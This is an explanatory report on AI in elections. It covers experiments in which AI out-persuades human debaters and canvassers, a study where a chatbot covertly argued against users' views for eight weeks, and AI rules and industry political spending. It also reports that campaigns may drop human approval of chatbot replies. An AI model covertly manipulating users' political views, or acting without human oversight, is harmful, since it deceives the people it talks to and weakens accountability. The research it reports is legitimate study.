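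Campaigns would gain from delegating conversations to AI if the AI changed more minds than people could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

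The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2, and randomly chosen members of the public by 4.7. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. In a later experiment, AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

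The AI's main advantage was the amount of information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent two sessions practising against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims. Requiring a person to approve every reply would slow a campaign's chatbot and might reduce its advantage, so competition could discourage human approval here too.

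AI also persuaded people to give money to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

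Most of the change in people's opinions did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore have to hold its conversations close to election day.

It would also have to get voters to talk. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

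Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

Campaigns also struggle to get voters to talk to their chatbots. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign that reported replies from only 1.7 per cent of the voters its chatbot targeted. At that rate, a campaign that texted a million people would have 17,000 conversations. If 13 in every 100 of those voters switched sides, a far more generous assumption than the experiments justify, the campaign would gain about 2,200 votes. Canvassers who had the same number of conversations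 and won over 7 in every 100 voters would gain about 1,200. The difference of about 1,000 votes would matter only in a very close race.

The saving in labour might matter more. Volunteers would need nearly 4,000 hours to hold 17,000 conversations of 14 minutes each, the typical length in the first experiment. A small campaign like Parsi's could not hold that many without AI.

If both parties used equally good AI, much of their gain might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the AI could then have the most influence, because they could decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

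### Whether parties that use AI win

The 2026 midterms are a poor test of Eisenpress's forecast. The results do not fit it, since Republicans produced most of the AI ads and lost, but a president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. Eisenpress was also predicting the effects of AI that shapes strategy, and a party can run deepfakes without letting AI choose its policies.

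Tadepalli gives another argument that AI persuasion had little effect. If the ads had worked, he reasons, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because October's polls would already have reflected any change of mind that an ad caused in September, and polls can be wrong for many reasons unrelated to advertising.

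Earlier attempts to use algorithms for strategy had mixed results at best. Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign used an algorithm called Ada to help decide where to send her and where to advertise. Ada ran about 400,000 simulated elections a day. After her defeat, *The Washington Post* reported that the campaign seemed to have recognised the importance of Michigan and Wisconsin too late. Ada was much simpler than today's AI, and one narrow defeat can't show whether the campaign would have done better without it.

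Parties that gave AI a role in leadership or policy have been tiny. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and promised to base his policies on voters' conversations with an AI version of himself. He came last, with 179 votes. In 2025, after failing to win a seat, Japan's Path to Rebirth party announced that an AI would become its leader. The party planned to have the AI distribute resources among members, who would decide their own political activities. Neither case shows what would happen if a major party let AI choose its platform or its candidates.

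Even if AI helped parties win, they might take a long time to find out. If it raised a party's chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent in each of 40 close races, the party would gain less than one seat on average, while luck would typically move its total by about three. A party gets only one noisy result every two years, so effective campaign methods would only slowly displace ineffective ones. Parties may still copy the last winner's methods, whether or not those methods helped.

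### Rules on AI in campaigns

Party conflict has helped to block national limits on AI in political advertising. In July 2024, the three Democrats on the Federal Communications Commission outvoted its two Republicans to propose requiring political ads on radio and television to disclose their use of AI, but the commission never adopted the rule. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that campaigns still had no general duty to disclose the use of AI, and that Democrats wanted to impose one if they retook Congress. Their victory in the midterms gives them a better chance of passing such a law, but President Trump could veto it.

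The states have gone much further, with support from both parties. By June 2026, more than 30 had passed laws that apply to AI-generated media in political ads. Most require a label rather than ban the content. Republican-controlled Mississippi and Democratic-controlled New Mexico both have such laws. California and North Dakota, which are just as far apart politically, both require campaigns to tell voters in the first message when they are texting with a bot.

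Rival parties can agree on rules that limit deepfakes because either might be the next victim. This reasoning resembles the insurance theory of courts, in which parties unsure of winning prefer a judge whom neither controls. It is weaker if one party makes nearly all the deepfakes, since that party would give up more by accepting a limit.

A lack of conflict does not guarantee limits on AI in campaigns either. Republicans controlled both chambers of the Texas legislature in 2025, but a bill requiring political ads to disclose their use of AI passed the House and stalled in the Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election, so the ban did not cover the Talarico ads that circulated in June.

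Enforcement may also come too late to affect the result. In July, after Jonathan Lockwood had lost the Republican primary for a seat in Congress, OPB (2026) reported that Oregon was investigating whether his series of AI videos had broken the state's two-year-old disclosure law. Courts can weaken these laws too. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated freedom of speech.

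Most of these laws regulate content and leave campaigns free to delegate to AI. A party can label its chatbot as required and still let it hold every conversation unsupervised. But voters who know they are talking to a machine may stop replying, which would make delegation less useful.

### The fight over state laws and the money behind it

The largest dispute over AI rules is about federal pre-emption, a national law that would override the states' own AI laws. The dispute has divided politicians within each party as well as between the parties. Supporters say companies can't work with 50 sets of rules. Opponents say Congress would remove existing protections without replacing them.

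In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation into a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Some Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, opposed federal pre-emption of state AI laws even though the president was from their own party. Madison had hoped that state officials would resist the national government in this way.

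The AI industry has put large sums into the same fight. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections), wants national rules to replace state ones. WYSU (2026) reported in June that the network had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races and had funded a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave the network $25 million. Another $100 million was linked to a large venture capital firm, according to News Times (2026).

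Public First, on the other side, supports stronger regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy. The commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic thus partly extends into politics, although the AI companies stress that they are independent of the political groups. This rivalry gives voters and politicians an organised case for regulation that a single dominant AI company would have had little reason to fund.

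Both networks support candidates from both parties, which may keep AI regulation from becoming a purely partisan issue and make bipartisan laws easier to pass. But donors who fund both parties can also discourage either one from campaigning for limits on AI. Al Olszewski lost a Republican congressional primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC backed by Brockman spent $877,000 on ads that helped his opponent. The margin was so large that the ads may not have decided the race, but other candidates could still take the loss as a warning that opposing the industry might hurt their own campaigns.
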